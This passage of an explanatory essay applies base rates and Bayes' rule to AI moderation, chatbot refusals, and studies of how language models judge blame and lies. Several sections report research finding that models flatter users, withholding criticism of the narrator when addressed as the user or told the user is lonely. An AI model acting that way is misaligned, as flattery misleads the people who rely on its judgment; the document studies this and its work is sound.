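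Their main measure is recall at 90 per cent precision, the share of violations a model catches when 90 per cent of its flags are correct. Reasoning models did badly on it at first because they have usually reached a conclusion before they write the verdict, so their scores cluster near 0 and 1 and no cut-off works well. On one task, recall was only 5 per cent, but it rose to 59 per cent when the model had to give an initial verdict, check specific points and then answer again. Finely graded scores matter most where violations are rare. At a base rate of 0.1 per cent, 90 per cent precision requires a likelihood ratio of about 9,000, so the platform must be able to tell strong evidence from overwhelming evidence.

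*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) tested three small open models, since superseded, on online comments of which 11 per cent were toxic, and then on a selection in which half were. Llama 3 caught 98 per cent of the toxic comments both times, but only 28 per cent of its flags were correct on the natural mix, compared with 76 per cent on the even one. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 30 per cent of harmless comments in both tests. If it did equally well on traffic like OpenAI's random samples, where 3.4 per cent of messages broke a rule, only about one flag in ten would be correct.

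### Judges who see fewer violations

The frequency of violations can also change the standard a judge applies. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 48 Harvard students 800 computer-generated faces, each for half a second, and asked whether the person was a threat. The faces ranged from very unthreatening to very threatening, as rated by other people. Half of the first 200 came from the threatening end. For one group, that share then fell to 6 per cent by the 351st face, and by the end these students were calling ambiguous faces threats that they would have judged harmless at the start. Students whose mix of faces stayed the same did not change their judgments.

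The effect also appeared in moral judgments. Another 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals for experiments. A third of the proposals were unethical at the start, and for one group the share fell to about 4 per cent. Those students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, such as one to give people a plant that would really cause itching as a remedy for it. In further experiments, students judged whether dots were blue or purple. Warning them that blue dots would become rarer did not remove the effect, and neither did asking them to be consistent and offering $10 to the five who were most consistent. The effect reversed when blue dots became more common.

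Judging more ambiguous faces to be threats as threats become rare is the opposite of what Bayes' rule recommends, since an ambiguous face is then less likely to be a threat. The faces and proposals had average ratings but no correct answers, so the experiments show that people's standard moved but not which standard was right. A moderation team could defend either standard, but moving between them without noticing is a problem. A team that eliminated the worst abuse might begin removing milder posts and report that abuse was as common as ever.

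Whether people widen or narrow a category as examples of it become rarer seems to depend on feedback. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot experiment online, analysing 51 people for whom the share of blue dots fell from 50 to 10 per cent. Without feedback, they called more of the ambiguous dots blue. When they learned after every dot whether they had been right, they called fewer dots blue. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice only that they are saying "blue" less often, and compensate, while people with feedback notice that more and more of their mistakes are false alarms, and become cautious. Caution can also make people miss real targets. In an earlier experiment the paper cites, people searching simulated baggage X-rays missed many more guns and knives when the share of bags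 containing one fell from 50 to 2 per cent. Regular audits may therefore stop moderators from removing harmless posts but also make them miss real violations.

Ghorbanpour and Fraser ran a test similar to Levari's on language models. They gave the models lists of sentences, of which 5 to 50 per cent were harmful, and asked them to identify the harmful ones. Llama 3 found a smaller share of the harmful sentences when they were rarer, the opposite of what a widening standard would produce. The share of all sentences it flagged was closer to the true share of harmful ones than when it judged the same sentences one at a time. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that the list gave the model a better idea of how many sentences were harmful, but not of which ones.

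In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor trained a tiny recurrent network, far simpler than a language model, to recognise two categories, one of which became rare halfway through training. When they tested the network on a mix where that category was rare, it identified only 61 per cent of the rare items but nearly all of the common ones. The network had learned from correct labels, which are a form of feedback, so the result fits what Lyu and colleagues found in people.

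The other items in a prompt can change a verdict even when the frequency of violations stays the same. To save money, developers often put many posts into one prompt and ask for a verdict on each. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, gave five small open models 2,000 items per task in random groups of 25, then regrouped the same items. When the models judged harmful comments or graded short answers, regrouping changed 11 to 22 per cent of decisions, 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points more than trivial changes to the prompt did. With four larger models, it changed 6 to 15 per cent. The models ranked items about as well as when they saw each item alone, so a developer who checked only their ranking would have missed the problem.

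When Xie and Alanwar substituted another group's texts or verdicts partway through, decisions changed too, so both the neighbouring posts and the model's own earlier answers affect its later decisions. They recommend judging ambiguous items one per prompt. This removes the influence of neighbouring posts, but also any information they might have given the model about how common violations are, so the developer has to supply the base rate in some other way.

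### One sender, or everyone who might send the message

A chatbot that receives a risky question has a different decision to make from a moderator. It usually can't check who is asking, and anyone who sends the same words in the same setting should expect much the same answer. Its reply is in effect a policy for everyone who might send that message. The cost rule then becomes:

**refuse when misusers × extra harm each could do > other senders × benefit each would get**

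Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed, and five of them mean to hurt someone. The chatbot should answer, because the answer protects the other 9,995 from an accident and the five could find the warning on the bottle. If 10,000 people ask for detailed instructions for making a nerve agent, and again five mean harm, the chatbot should refuse, because one success could kill a great many people and the others lose little by going without.

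Each sender is 99.95 per cent likely to be harmless in both cases. A chatbot can therefore refuse a request while being nearly certain that the sender is innocent, and if it words the refusal as an accusation, it will be wrong almost every time. Conversely, it could reasonably explain how to get round a school's web filter even if most people who ask mean to break the school's rules, because the harm is small.

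The relevant base rate is the share of misusers among people who send a given message in a given setting. A question about lethal doses comes from a different group on a hospital's internal system than on an anonymous app. The moderation policy can also change the group, as Kaplow observed of legal rules. If a chatbot gives dangerous details to anyone who claims to be a nurse, more people with bad intentions will make that claim, and the claim will become weaker evidence of good faith.

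Suspending an account is a verdict on a person, so it needs evidence about that person, which several messages can supply. Suppose one account in 5,000 belongs to someone planning violence, and an alarming message is five times as likely from such a person as from anyone else. One such message raises the probability that the sender is planning violence from 0.02 to 0.1 per cent. Five raise it to 38 per cent if each is independent evidence. But a novelist writing a thriller might send all five for the same innocent reason, and then they provide little more evidence than one would.

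### When to err towards removal

Many researchers and platforms think that missing a severe violation is much worse than removing a harmless post. *RAG-Safe* (Salinas-Medina and Liu, 2026) calls missed harmful content the dominant risk in safety-critical moderation. In a small test, its system raised recall from 0.44 to about 0.56 and left overall accuracy at about 0.66. If accuracy did not change, the system flagged roughly one more harmless item for each extra violation it caught. That might look acceptable on an evenly mixed test, but at a base rate of 1 per cent, the same change in error rates would flag 99 more harmless posts for each extra violation caught.

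Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a wrongful removal is. Suppose, in the staged system above, that missing a threat is 100 times as bad as removing a harmless message. The platform should then remove any message that is more than about 1 per cent likely to be a threat. A message that only the first classifier has flagged is 1.9 per cent likely to be one, so if the platform had to decide at once, it should remove all 101,880 flagged messages, nearly all of them harmless. But if the stronger model can check them first, the messages it clears are only 0.2 per cent likely to be threats and should stay up. Adding this check means the platform misses 190 threats but keeps 97,980 harmless messages up, which is the better outcome even when each missed threat counts 100 times as much as a wrongful removal.

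A message that the stronger model passed on and the human reviewer then cleared is still 8 per cent likely to be a threat. That is well above the threshold for removal, so the platform should take the message down whatever the reviewer finds. The reviewer's finding does matter for deciding whether to suspend the writer. If wrongly suspending someone is ten times as bad as failing to suspend a person who made a threat, the threshold for suspension is 91 per cent, and only messages that the reviewer has confirmed reach it. The case for erring towards removal therefore supports taking messages down early, but it doesn't justify treating their writers as offenders, as a platform does when it counts every removal as a strike against the account.

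Strong evidence can resolve the dilemma. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US centre that collects reports of child sexual abuse material, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of the uploaded file with those of known abuse images. A harmless photograph almost never matches, so a match is very likely to be a violation even though very few users upload such material. Another 2,018 reports came from a classifier that looks for images nobody has catalogued. Its verdicts are weaker evidence and need more checking before anyone sends a report, because a report can lead to a police visit.

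Appeals show some of the harm done to wrongly accused users. Over the same six months, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. The total includes bans for breaching its terms of service and its rules on supported countries, so many of the bans had nothing to do with harmful messages. If every user who did not appeal deserved the ban, 0.4 per cent of bans were wrong. If users who did not appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, nearly 11 per cent were wrong, or about 1.2 million. The true rate is probably between the two, because someone who runs a thousand spam accounts has less reason to appeal than someone who has lost years of work.

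The share of appeals that succeed has risen. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) records 1.1 million bans, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals in the second half of 2024, so about 4 per cent of appeals succeeded. More wrongful bans would explain the increase, but so would more generous reviewers or a change in the kinds of account Anthropic bans. Checking a random sample of all bans, including those nobody appealed, would show how many are wrong.

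## How language models assign blame in everyday conflicts

Nobody can draw a random sample of everyday conflicts, so researchers who study how language models assign blame rely heavily on the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole". A poster describes a conflict from their own life and asks whether they were in the wrong. Readers can reply that the poster is at fault, that the other party is, that both or neither are, or that they need more information. Readers also vote on the replies, and the one with the highest score determines the official verdict.

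### Why the forum does not supply a base rate

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, collected 10,826 posts from October 2022 to March 2023. Readers blamed the poster alone in 17 per cent of them and the other party alone in 76.4 per cent. Each remaining verdict accounted for roughly 2 per cent.

The forum's readers blame far fewer than half of posters because people choose which quarrels to submit, and someone who feels wronged has more reason to write than someone who knows they behaved badly. Readers also hear only the poster's account, although the forum's description includes a request to "give us both sides of the story". The low figure therefore doesn't show that people are usually in the right when they quarrel. If both parties to every quarrel posted and exactly one was at fault, readers who judged correctly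 would blame half of all posters.

The split also depends on which posts researchers keep. Zhou, Smith and Lee (2021), in *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, used 22,795 posts from late 2018 and early 2019. They kept only posts with at least 20 comments and one of the two verdicts that blame a single side, and found the poster at fault in 40.3 per cent. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's later sample, the poster was at fault in 18 per cent of posts with those two verdicts.

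In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 22,451 posts from 2024 to remove the forum's style. They kept only the 7.2 per cent that the model never recognised as coming from the forum. On those posts, 63 per cent of readers' comments blamed the poster and 27 per cent did not. These figures are shares of comments, not of official verdicts, and the filter probably kept an unusual selection of quarrels.

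None of these figures is the right prior for a chatbot. People may privately tell a chatbot about shameful episodes they would never describe to thousands of strangers, so narrators who are at fault could be more common among chatbot users than on the forum.

### Seven models on the same posts

Sachdeva and van Nuenen gave the posts to seven models, all since superseded, and asked each to choose one of the forum's five verdicts. The last column of the table shows Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when two judges always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

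| Judge | Blamed the poster alone | Blamed the other party alone | Agreement with readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum readers | 17% | 76.4% | |
| GPT-4 | 12.7% | 75% | 0.34 |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 7.3% | 88.1% | 0.21 |
| Claude Haiku | 8.3% | 86.9% | 0.17 |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.3% | 55.3% | 0.16 |
| Gemma 7B | 14.7% | 60.8% | −0.03 |
| Llama 2 7B | 79.2% | 1% | −0.29 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.2% | 7.6% | −0.52 |

Matching how often readers blame posters is much easier than matching their verdict on each one. GPT-4 blamed and cleared posters about as often as the readers did, but often disagreed with them about which posters were to blame. Mistral mostly blamed both parties or neither.

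In one post, a woman refused to go into a shop to buy emergency contraception for her 18-year-old sister, who has social anxiety. The top reply blamed the poster because of what was at stake for the sister. The seven models gave four different verdicts, and most treated the conflict as a question of whether to help someone face a fear.

The differences between models are largely systematic. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen repeated the test, Claude Haiku's agreement with its own earlier verdicts was 0.89 and GPT-4's was 0.85. Llama 2 was much less consistent, at 0.37, but it still blamed nearly everyone. The models behaved as if they had different starting assumptions, different thresholds for blame, or both, and a verdict alone is not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

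### What each mix of posts rewards

If readers find 20 per cent of posters at fault, a model that always absolves the poster will agree with them on 80 per cent of a natural mix of posts, 50 per cent of a balanced set, and none of a set in which every poster is at fault. A model that always blames the poster will score 20, 50 and 100 per cent on the same sets. The mix of posts in a test can therefore favour lenient or harsh models.

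The mix of cases matters for real models too. In *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2025) tested five models on 847 of the forum's top-rated posts, after removing contested cases. Readers had blamed the poster in 454 of them. The table applies the error rates of three of the models to different mixes of blamed and unblamed posters.

| Judge | 20% of posters at fault | Half at fault | All at fault |
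|---|---|---|---|
| Always absolves | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| Always blames | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Claude 4.0 Sonnet | 83.3% | 77.8% | 68.5% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 81.6% | 70.1% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.6% | 74.3% | 73.8% |

On the natural mix of posts, Gemini ranks last of the three models and below a program that finds nobody at fault. It ranks first on the set where every poster is at fault. Tuning a model on either set would push it towards one answer.

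Li and colleagues also combined the five models by majority vote. The majority cleared 36.0 per cent of the posters whom readers had blamed, and blamed 9.9 per cent of those whom readers had cleared. Li and colleagues call this a systematic bias towards leniency. The asymmetry is real, but one would also expect it from a judge whose prior matched the forum's base rates.

If the error rates stayed the same in a set of 1,000 posts with 200 posters at fault, the models' majority verdict would wrongly absolve 72 posters and wrongly blame 79. It would blame 207 people in all, close to the actual 200. The majority verdict looks lenient in Li and colleagues' test because more than half of the posters there were at fault, which the models had no way of knowing. The models might make more mistakes on contested posts, so this doesn't prove that their leniency is well judged, but unequal error rates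 on a nearly even set can't show that it is excessive.

Test sets that contain only posters at fault are the least informative. On the one used for *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a model that blamed nearly everyone regardless of the facts would have seemed frank. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that each gave almost every post a single label. Before they were trained to follow instructions, SmolLM3, a small open model, absolved only 0.2 per cent of 2,000 posters at fault, while OLMo 3 absolved 99.7 per cent.

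Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, tested eight models on 2,000 posters whom readers had blamed and 2,000 whom they had cleared. The models absolved between 18 and 65 per cent of the blamed posters, with an average of 42 per cent. This is a conservative figure, because they counted a reply as blaming the poster if it acknowledged any wrongdoing. They reported the rate of absolving blamed posters separately from the rate of blaming cleared ones, which exposes a model that always gives the same answer. Readers can also use the two rates to work out the overall error rate for whatever mix of blamed and cleared posters they think realistic.

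All of these scores treat the forum's verdict as correct. That verdict comes from one highly rated reply, so a post that divides readers almost evenly counts the same as one that nearly everyone condemns. Russo and colleagues instead compared the share of readers who thought the behaviour acceptable with the share of a model's repeated answers that said so. The two shares were close when at least 90 per cent of readers agreed. When readers split about evenly, the best single models were off by about 34 percentage points on average, often because they were overconfident and gave the same answer nearly every time.

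When a model is given only one side of a conflict, the sensible reply may be to ask about the other. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's test, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Gemma never chose the verdict that asks for more information. Researchers have rarely tested whether models can tell when they need to know more. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found that three tested this, while 52 scored the models against a reference verdict.

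### The same quarrel, told differently

A verdict based on what happened should rarely change when the story is retold in other words. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 posts from early 2025, had one model rewrite them in 11 ways, and asked four others for verdicts. Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, changed 7.5 per cent of verdicts. That is within the models' normal range of variation, since they gave inconsistent verdicts on 4 to 13 per cent of posts even when the text stayed the same.

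Changing the point of view altered 24.3 per cent of verdicts. One version kept the first person but dropped the forum's jargon and ended with "Am I at fault?" The other told the story in the third person and called the poster "the main person". Two reviewers checked 100 rewritten posts and agreed that all of them kept the central conflict.

Changing the instructions affected the verdicts even more. On a sample of 1,200 original and rewritten posts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved the instructions to a different part of the prompt, asked for the explanation before the verdict, or gave the model the story with no instructions. The structured formats agreed with each other only 67.6 per cent of the time, and all three formats produced the same verdict in 35.7 per cent of cases. The sample exaggerates this instability because it contained equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, so cases where nobody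 is to blame, on which the models were least stable, were far more common in it than on the forum. Even so, a developer could unintentionally change the share of users a chatbot blames by rearranging the prompt.

Human readers' verdicts also vary with how a story is worded. Zhou and colleagues found that posters whom readers cleared more often wrote about themselves in the passive voice, as in "I was removed from the bridal party". Posters whom readers blamed described themselves slightly more often as the one acting. The wording may have influenced the readers, but people who feel guilty may also write differently. In that case, the wording is evidence of fault, and a judge is right to use it.

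### Both sides of one quarrel

A better test gives the model both sides of the same dispute and counts how often it clears both people. Researchers start with a forum post whose readers cleared the writer and blamed the other person. They then rewrite the post from the other person's point of view and ask the model about each version separately. Whatever the base rate of fault on the forum, a model that clears both people contradicts the readers' judgment of the other person.

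Two studies from November 2026 used this test. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) gave 1,000 pairs to ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, running each model through both the programming interface that developers use and the company's public chat interface. DeepSeek absolved both parties in 82.3 per cent of pairs through the programming interface but in 43.0 per cent through the chat interface. ChatGPT absolved both parties 24.2 percentage points more often in the chat interface.

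Companies add their own instructions and other features to their chat products, but Klem and Peters could not tell which of these caused the differences. Most studies of flattery use the programming interface, so their results may not apply to the chat products the public uses.

Yang and colleagues used 1,591 pairs to run the test on three small open models whose developers have published versions from each stage of training. Instruction training teaches a model from example answers, and preference training then rewards the kinds of answer that raters like. The table gives the share of pairs in which the model absolved both parties.

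| Model | Before instruction training | After instruction training | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.1% | 71.0% | 47.0% | 60.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 98.6% | 81.1% | 87.6% | 87.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 76.3% | 97.5% | 99.4% | 99.7% |

The finished Tülu 3 absolved almost everyone, so users could learn nothing from its verdicts. The first figure for SmolLM3 shows a gap in the test. A model that blames everyone never absolves both parties, so it appears to pass. A complete report would also give the share of pairs in which the model blamed both parties and the share in which it blamed only the person readers blamed.

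The test has two other weaknesses. The second account is a retelling of the first, so it lacks whatever the other person would have added in their own defence. Both studies also made the model choose between two labels. A model that classed a conflict as an honest misunderstanding had to clear both people, although readers do so in only about 2 per cent of posts.

Absolving both parties can be rational for a judge who hears one story at a time. If the judge assumes that 20 per cent of narrators are at fault, a story needs a likelihood ratio above 4 before fault becomes more likely than not. If the guilty party's account has a ratio of 3, the judge puts the probability of fault at 43 per cent and clears both the guilty and the innocent party. Each verdict follows from the prior, but the prior is wrong for these pairs, in which half of the narrators are at fault.

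The prior would also be wrong for a chatbot that both partners in a couple consult after every argument. If it tells both partners they weren't at fault, each may become more certain that the other should apologise. Putting both accounts in one prompt would fix this, because the two parties are then interchangeable, so the model can fairly start from even odds and has to compare the stories.

### A prior about narrators, or flattery?

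A lenient verdict can reflect a reasonable belief about narrators. Most narrators on the forum are not at fault, and a judge who knows this should need substantial evidence before blaming one. A narrator's favourable account should add little evidence of innocence, though people tend to believe what others tell them, a habit known as truth bias. Suppose that 20 per cent of posters are at fault, and that 70 per cent of them give a favourable account of themselves, compared with 90 per cent of blameless posters. A favourable account then lowers the probability of fault only from 20 to 16 per cent. An unfavourable one raises it to 43 per cent, so a judge who thinks wrongly blaming a poster is as bad as wrongly excusing one would still not blame the poster.

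Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, also produces lenient verdicts, but it makes the model's answer depend on whom it is addressing as well as on what happened. Researchers can separate this effect from other causes of leniency by keeping the story fixed and changing the listener.

Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, compared how seven models judged 200 posts when each was presented as a third party's and as the user's own. They first asked each model to comment on "the narrator's actions" and took the majority of five answers. Then they sent the same text as a message from the user. Models that had criticised the narrator often stopped doing so. Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld the smallest share of its critical judgments, 27.7 per cent, and Llama 3.3 withheld the largest, 46.3 per cent.

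GPT-5 withheld 40.6 per cent of its critical judgments when it spoke to the user, but went on to blame only 3.5 per cent of the narrators it had previously cleared. Random inconsistency would not produce such a lopsided result. A prior about narrators doesn't explain it either, because the narrator, the facts and the one-sided account were the same both times.

Models also withheld more critical judgments when the instructions mentioned the user's mood. The share withheld rose by a further 12.9 percentage points on average when the user was said to have been feeling lonely lately, 10.3 points for distress and 7.8 for joy. Recent loneliness is almost no evidence of whether someone was at fault in a quarrel, so a judge weighing only the evidence would have ignored it.

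This is the best evidence that some of the leniency is flattery, but the two prompts made different requests. The first asked for a comment on the narrator's behaviour, while the second was just the post, and a reply that offered sympathy and no criticism counted as clearing the user. Some models may have treated the post alone as a request for support. A better comparison would ask for a verdict in the same words both times. This flaw matters less for the effect of mood, because the wording of the post and the request did not change in that comparison.

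Other findings are hard to explain as simple flattery. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva added sentences such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" to some posts, the verdicts often became harsher, whereas flattery would have led the models to agree with the narrator more often. Admissions such as "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" also increased blame. The models seem to have treated both kinds of remark as evidence about the narrator, which is reasonable, at least for the admissions.

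In Yang and colleagues' experiment, most of the leniency was already there after instruction training. Preference training then changed the share of pairs in which both parties were cleared, raising it by 6.5 points in OLMo 3 and 1.9 points in Tülu 3 and lowering it by 24 points in SmolLM3. Flattery is usually attributed to people rewarding it when they rate a model's answers. Those ratings could still be a cause here, because larger models that had themselves been through preference training wrote many of the example answers used in instruction training. The results suggest that developers who want franker verdicts should also look at the examples they train on.

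A considerate tone can also be mistaken for leniency. Many tests of flattery score a reply for sympathy, hedging and acceptance of the user's account. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite human replies that blamed the poster, to acknowledge the poster's point of view while keeping the verdict. The verdict survived in 97.9 per cent of cases, but the rewritten replies scored much higher for flattery. In a separate experiment, 200 people compared original and rewritten replies. They rated the rewritten human replies 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale and thought the poster would be more likely to listen to them. Tests that penalise such replies measure tone rather than judgment, since a considerate reply that still says the user was wrong is good advice.

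Isley and colleagues also found that asking a model to be more receptive could make it more deferential, but not if the model settled on its own judgment before writing the reply. This makes the first judgment more important, and it may be no better than the softened one. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 commented on the narrators as third parties, it blamed them in 94 per cent of the 200 posts. If only a fifth of those narrators were at fault, replies that repeated these judgments would wrongly blame about three users in four.

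## How language models judge lies and criminal guilt

A model that receives one side of a quarrel must decide how much to believe the person telling it. Psychologists have studied that decision for decades by giving people a mixture of true and false statements and asking which are false. Unlike researchers who study quarrels, they control the share of lies, so they can see whether people's verdicts change with it. In criminal cases, by contrast, the account usually comes from the accusers, so a model that takes it at face value will convict too readily.

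### Why people believe each other

In his truth-default theory, the communication researcher Timothy Levine argues that people presume others are honest unless something makes them suspicious, and that this usually works because most statements are honest. He measures the presumption by truth bias, the share of statements that a person judges honest. In his research, this share has always been above one half. Levine finds that a few prolific liars tell most of the lies, so the average rate of lying overstates how often a typical person lies.

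People who presume honesty recognise truths more often than lies, so their score depends on the mix of statements. Hee Sun Park and Levine put this in a formula in 2001:

**accuracy = share of truths × accuracy on truths + share of lies × accuracy on lies**

A judge who correctly identifies 70 per cent of true statements and 40 per cent of lies scores 55 per cent on an even mix. When nine in ten statements are true, the same judge scores 67 per cent despite being no better at spotting lies. Levine, Clare and colleagues tested whether accuracy depends on the share of true statements in this way in *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy* (2014), which reports three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 people. Accuracy rose linearly with the share of honest statements, whether the judges took part in the conversation or only watched.

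Someone who believed every statement would do better still, scoring 90 per cent when nine in ten are true. The 70/40 judge's accusations are also poor evidence, because this judge accuses 40 per cent of liars and 30 per cent of honest speakers, a likelihood ratio of 1.3. If one statement in ten is a lie, only about 13 per cent of the accusations are correct.

Across many experiments, people judge about 54 per cent of statements correctly. Levine attributes this to most people lying well and a few lying badly. If one liar in six gave themselves away and judges guessed about everybody else, they would score 54 per cent on an even mix of true and false statements. In everyday life, people catch most lies later, through a confession or evidence that contradicts the speaker. A speaker's demeanor is therefore weak evidence, and a judge with no other evidence should stay close to the base rate.

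### Models that believe nearly everyone or hardly anyone

Early language models judged statements honest more often than people did. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) found that models called 67 to 99 per cent of statements honest, depending on the prompt, compared with 59 to 64 per cent for human judges.

A later model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash (since superseded), tended to judge people honest in one setting and dishonest in another. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies in which the model judged whether people in recordings were lying. The studies varied the share of lies, the length and type of recording, and the character the model was told to adopt. It was most accurate when people talked about their feelings towards friends, where 57.7 per cent of its verdicts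 were correct and it judged 71.7 per cent of the speakers honest.

When interrogators asked people whether they had cheated, the same model called more than three-quarters of them liars. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025) reports that in one of the studies the model recognised 85.8 per cent of lies but only 19.5 per cent of truths. Because it also accused 80.5 per cent of the honest speakers, an accusation had a likelihood ratio of 1.07, which is almost no evidence of lying. An earlier version of the paper, *The (In)Efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments*, describes this as a "strong guilt bias in transgression denials".

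*Can AI detect when a person is lying*, by Cohen, reports that a language model judged 42.7 per cent of interviews correctly when they averaged a little over two minutes. When the mix matched real life, with few lies, its accuracy fell to 15.9 per cent, although people judge more than 70 per cent of such interviews correctly. The model probably did not change how it judged speakers. If the higher figure came from an even mix of lies and truths, and one speaker in ten lied in the realistic mix, a model that believed about 9 per cent of honest speakers and caught about 76 per cent of liars would produce both scores. If the model had allowed for the rarity of lies, it would have believed more people, and its accuracy should have risen.

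A model that judges recordings one at a time has to guess from the setting how common lies are. It can reasonably be more suspicious of someone under interrogation than of someone describing a friend. But if few of those interrogated are lying, a model with such weak evidence should still believe nearly all of them.

Cohen reports that telling the model to judge as a federal investigator or a first-year student changed how often it believed people but did not make it meaningfully more accurate. Levine has found a similar pattern in people, which he calls the probing effect. Observers are more likely to believe a speaker who has been questioned than one who gives the same answer unprompted, but they are no better at telling truths from lies.

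### Telling a model how common lies are

Researchers can also state the base rate in the prompt. In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) gave eight models 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, and collected 4,800 verdicts using three prompts. One prompt neutrally asked whether the writer was lying or telling the truth, another warned that the text might be deceptive, and the third gave the true base rate of 50 per cent. The table compares the neutral prompt with the base-rate prompt for their six main models, all since superseded. Models marked with an asterisk are reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

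| Model | Reviews called honest, neutral prompt | Reviews called honest, base rate given | Accuracy, neutral prompt | Accuracy, base rate given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3* | 57.5% | 56.5% | 67.0% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.5% | 85.0% | 54.5% | 62.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet* | 66.5% | 39.0% | 69.5% | 63.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79.5% | 55.5% | 62.5% | 55.5% |
| DeepSeek R1* | 92.5% | 74.5% | 52.5% | 56.5% |
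| DeepSeek V3 | 60.0% | 52.5% | 54.0% | 52.5% |

Telling the models the base rate lowered the average share of reviews they called honest from 75 to 61 per cent, closer to the true 50. Average accuracy hardly changed, from 60 per cent with the neutral prompt to 59 with the base rate. Accuracy rose for GPT-4.1 and R1, which had called almost every review honest, but fell for both Claude models. GPT-4.1 still called 85 per cent of the reviews honest when told that half were fake, so it did not strictly treat the base rate as its prior.

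The base rate in the prompt was always one half, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would become more trusting if told that nine reviews in ten were honest. A model that used the number would, but one that only reacted to the mention of deception might become more suspicious. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results give some reason to suspect the latter, because a warning that a text might be deceptive, with no number attached, cut the share of texts the model called honest from 66.5 to 29 per cent.

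Across the three prompts, the reasoning models called an average of 59 per cent of reviews honest, compared with 71 per cent for the other models. Barkett and colleagues suggest that working in steps interrupts the tendency to accept statements as true. The pattern is not reliable, however, because DeepSeek's reasoning model called many more reviews honest than its ordinary one did, and o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model tested separately, identified only 7 per cent of the fake reviews with the neutral prompt.

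Barkett and colleagues describe models that recognise truths well and lies badly as sycophantic. But the reviews came from strangers, not from the user, so judging them honest would not flatter the user. A high prior for honesty would produce the same pattern, and it can be an advantage when most reviews are real. Across the three prompts, GPT-4.1 recognised 98 per cent of real reviews and 16 per cent of fakes. On a website where one review in ten was fake, it would be right about 90 per cent of the time. The model with the best single result, o3 after the warning about deception, recognised 74 per cent of real reviews and 75 per cent of fakes, and would be right about 74 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1 would rarely call a review fake, but it would be right nearly half the time when it did, compared with a quarter of the time for o3. It would still miss most fakes, so it would be a poor choice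 for a website that wanted to find them.

Newer work finds the same sensitivity to instructions. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) tested language models that could consult written theories of lying before judging statements. Overall, the models were right 54.6 per cent of the time, about as often as people, and called 58.3 per cent of statements honest. They called 88.1 per cent honest when using truth-default theory, but only 32.2 per cent when using the verifiability approach, which treats a lack of checkable detail as a sign of lying. A developer who gives a model a theory of lying may therefore be setting its prior unintentionally.

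Adding a person does not necessarily correct the model's starting assumption, because the person has one too. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports an experiment in which an AI lie detector was 90 per cent accurate alone but only 76 per cent accurate when people worked with it. The researchers suggest that people overrate their own ability to spot lies and, because they presume honesty, are reluctant to accept an accusation. That reluctance lowered accuracy in the experiment but would be more sensible in ordinary life. If the detector is right about 90 per cent of truths and 90 per cent of lies, and one statement in ten is a lie, only half of its accusations are correct.

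### Case files that lean towards guilt

Programs for legal judgment prediction read a description of a case and predict the court's verdict. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, give two reasons why these programs lean towards conviction. Developers usually take the facts from written judgments, which tend to follow the prosecution's account, and acquittals are scarce in the data. A model trained on such data can learn that any defendant is probably guilty. That prior may be accurate for the data, but relying on it treats the charge itself as evidence, which the presumption of innocence forbids.

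A prosecutor's account is also weak evidence, because prosecutors describe a crime whether or not the defendant committed it. If their accounts of guilty and innocent defendants read much alike, the verdict depends mainly on what the judge assumed before reading them.

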